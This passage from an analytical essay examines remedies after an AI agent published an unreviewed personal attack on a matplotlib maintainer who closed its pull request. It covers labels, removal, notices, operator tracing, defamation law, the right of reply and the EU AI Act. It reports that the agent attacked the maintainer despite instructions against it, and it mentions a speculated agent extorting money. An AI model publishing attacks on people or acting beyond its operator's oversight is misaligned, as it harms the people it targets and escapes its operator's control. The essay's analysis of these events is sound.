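Slowing down sharing would give the accused time to answer. In 2020 Twitter began asking users who tried to share an article they hadn't opened if they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. The same prompt on the agent's post would have sent more people to a one-sided account, and a prompt would have had to point them to the pull request to help Shambaugh.

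An AI label is the easiest measure to add, but labels barely change how much people agree with a text. They can also be wrong, with human text passed off as AI or AI text as human. Shambaugh mentions an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a network for agents. If readers or courts were more lenient towards software than towards people, anyone with a grudge could write an attack and blame it on an agent.

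### Remove the post or keep it?

GitHub's acceptable use policies forbid defamatory content, harassment and "automated inauthentic activity". GitHub has full discretion over enforcement and can remove content or suspend or close an account, subject to appeal. The policies don't mention the alternative of putting a notice on a disputed post.

Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, and he had a practical reason to want the posts to stay up. Outsiders could compare his version of events with the agent's log only because the log was public.

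Preserving a post, even with a notice, can leave more readers persuaded than removing it. To extend the earlier example, suppose an account would persuade 3,000 readers in all, and 60% of them arrive before anyone acts, roughly as with notes on X. If the host then removes the post, 1,800 people stay persuaded. If the host leaves it up with a notice that changes the minds of half the later readers, 2,400 do. Neither measure reaches the 1,800 who have already left.

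The example depends on removal working, but copies of a notorious post usually survive. Deletion also leaves people uncertain, as it did when *Ars Technica* took down its article. A commenter under Schneier's post asked what share of the article's readers had seen the retraction, and nobody could answer.

A host could get most of the benefits of both removing a post and keeping it available by replacing it with a short notice that gives both sides' positions, linking to the original, and asking search engines not to list the original. Researchers, courts and the accused could still read it. Someone who searched for Shambaugh's name before a job interview would be less likely to see the accusation without the response to it. If a post reveals a home address or threatens someone, removal is better, and the host can keep a private copy as evidence.

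### Who answers for an agent?

Shambaugh sees the *Ars Technica* affair as an example of accountability working. The site had a reputation to protect, it admitted the error, and readers told it what they thought in more than 1,300 comments under its statement. Shambaugh argues that an untraceable agent faces no such pressure, and calls for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce.

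GitHub's terms of service, in effect since 27 April 2026, already allow only humans to create accounts. A person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, and its owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine does, even if other people direct it. This contradicts Rathbun's argument that its operator bore little responsibility. But the owner of a free account only has to supply a valid email address, not a real name, so GitHub may not know who the owner is.

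While the search for Rathbun's operator was still on, Shambaugh suggested a way to verify anyone who came forward. The person would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This proves that the person controls the account and lets them stay anonymous, but it doesn't reveal what they told the agent to do.

Searching publicly for an anonymous operator can hurt the wrong person. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. Motives are also hard to determine from outside. An hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, someone created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun, which gave somebody a reason to want publicity. Shambaugh thought opportunistic strangers were more likely to be behind it.

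Full public registration of operators would expose people who have good reasons to be anonymous. Someone who criticises an employer or a government through an agent may need as much protection as someone who writes the criticism themselves. Instead, the host could check the operator's identity, keep it private, and reveal it only on a court's order. This would still fail if the operator gave false details or moved the blog to a host that doesn't ask, and a leak of the host's records would expose every operator in them.

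A commenter on Shambaugh's blog proposed charging AI agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each pull request, so that operators would be more careful about deploying them. Another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from someone.

### Defamation and the right of reply

The law in most countries already lets people sue over false and damaging statements. A commenter under Schneier's post thought things would improve only once courts treated an AI as a tool, like a car or a gun, and held its operator just as responsible for what it does, though intent and negligence would still matter. Rathbun's operator says they neither ordered nor read the agent's post, so the argument in their case would be about negligence, and their message to the agent, "you respond, dont ask me", would be hard to defend in court.

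American defamation law would probably not cover the most damaging part of the post, the agent's theory that Shambaugh felt threatened. A claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact, and courts tend to treat a guess about someone's motives as opinion when the facts behind it are disclosed. The agent introduced its theory with "Here's what I think actually happened" and quoted the closure. Defamation law is therefore weakest against the claim that a correction is also least able to refute. Shambaugh would have had a better chance with the statement that he hid comments out of panic, but most of that accusation is also about his state of mind.

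Shambaugh would also have had to find someone to sue. US courts can order a website to identify an anonymous user, usually after the claimant shows that the case has some merit, but an email address may not be enough to identify anyone. US law has long protected hosts from most claims over what their users post. Suing the company that made the model is difficult too. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the false answer hadn't believed it. An agent's blog post has many more readers, some of whom do believe it, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen in a case like Shambaugh's.

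A right of reply suits claims about motive better, because nobody has to prove the claims false. A reply posted beside the accusation would also reach the people who read it. French law has given people named on a website this right since 2004, and the publisher must post the reply free of charge within three days of receiving it. Hobby publishers may hide their names from the public if their host knows who they are, which is close to the compromise on anonymity described above. A right of reply would face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to publish.

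### What the EU now requires

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly, and must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin, so that grace period has just ended.

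The penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm notes that the Act covers American businesses whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

Article 50 would have changed little in the matplotlib case, even if it had been in force in February. The agent's website already identified it as an AI agent, and a quarrel over one pull request may not be a matter of public interest. The operator also appears to have been a hobbyist, and the Act doesn't treat someone who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would have required a label even on private content if it could influence political opinion once it spread on social platforms, but Rathbun's post was hardly political.

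The exemption for reviewed text may be more useful than the label. As the Apache Software Foundation reads the Act, a publisher can leave off the label if a human has reviewed the text and a named person takes editorial responsibility for it. This encourages review and accountability, both of which Rathbun's post lacked. Apache warns that the review has to be genuine, and that paperwork doesn't protect a project whose bot merges its own work unread. An operator who doesn't want to review the text can simply add the label, which takes no effort and doesn't change the post.

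The rules for agents are also less developed than those for text and pictures. Forkast (2026) reports that the Commission has published guidance on when agents must identify themselves, but that the industry's code of practice on marking AI content, signed by about 190 companies, does not cover this. Machine-readable marks could eventually help a host find agents that hide that they are AI. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject the claim that marking makes the writing worse. Heavy rewording can weaken such marks, and someone who runs an open model at home can leave them out.

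### Complaints worth hearing

An agent can be right, for example when it finds that a maintainer has slipped malicious code into a library that millions of people use. Every hour that the warning waits for approval does harm. If the operator planted the code, requiring their approval lets them block the warning.

Suppose agents want to publish 100 accusations about named people, and 10 are well founded. Operators who review them all block 80% of the unfounded ones and mistakenly block 20% of the well-founded ones. That prevents 72 unfair accusations and loses 2 good warnings, so review is worthwhile unless losing a good warning does more than 36 times as much harm as publishing an unfair accusation. Losing a complaint about a closed pull request plainly doesn't do that much harm, but losing a warning about malicious code might. That is a reason to let agents report security problems privately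 to a project without approval, and to more than one person in case the first is involved in the problem.

A rule requiring approval for posts about named people would have barely affected Rathbun's complaint about policy. The agent could still have argued at any length that projects should judge code on its merits, and published immediately, as long as it left out Shambaugh. Operators who review their own agents' posts aren't censoring anyone. A law requiring such review would raise harder questions about free expression, especially if officials decided which posts needed it.

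None of this constrains an operator who wants to cause harm, runs an open model and publishes through a host that ignores complaints. In the table below, only the measures applied at the point of reading don't need that operator's help, but they need the help of whoever shows people the link.

| Measure | What it changes | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves posts about named people | Whether the account appears | Strong that enforced approval can block a post; none on how carefully operators read | Careless operators switch it off |
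| Instructions against personal attacks | Whether the account appears | Weak; Rathbun attacked despite one | The model may not follow them |
| Model training against personal attacks | Whether the account appears | No direct test on agents' accounts of disputes | People can retrain open models |
| Other party's reply beside the account | Whether readers meet the other side | Good in the laboratory, untested on websites | Readers may skip it |
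| Question about the missing side | Whether readers allow for the other side | One experiment with 149 students | Readers may dismiss it |
| Slower sharing | How many people read the account before a reply exists | Indirect, from the timing of notes on X | Delays true warnings too |
| AI label | What readers know about the author | Many experiments, mostly with little effect on agreement | Adds none of the missing facts |
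| Removal | How many later readers see the account | Follows from the removal itself, if no copies spread | Destroys the public record |
| Notice on a preserved post | Whether later readers meet the other side | Indirect, from experiments on corrections | Misses earlier readers |
| Host can trace the operator | Whether someone answers for the account | No direct test of whether it deters attacks | False details and hosts that don't ask |
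| Defamation claim | Whether someone answers for the account | Few rulings on AI output | Rarely reaches guesses about motive |
| Legal right of reply | Whether readers meet the other side | Same as for a reply beside the account | Constitutional obstacle in the United States |
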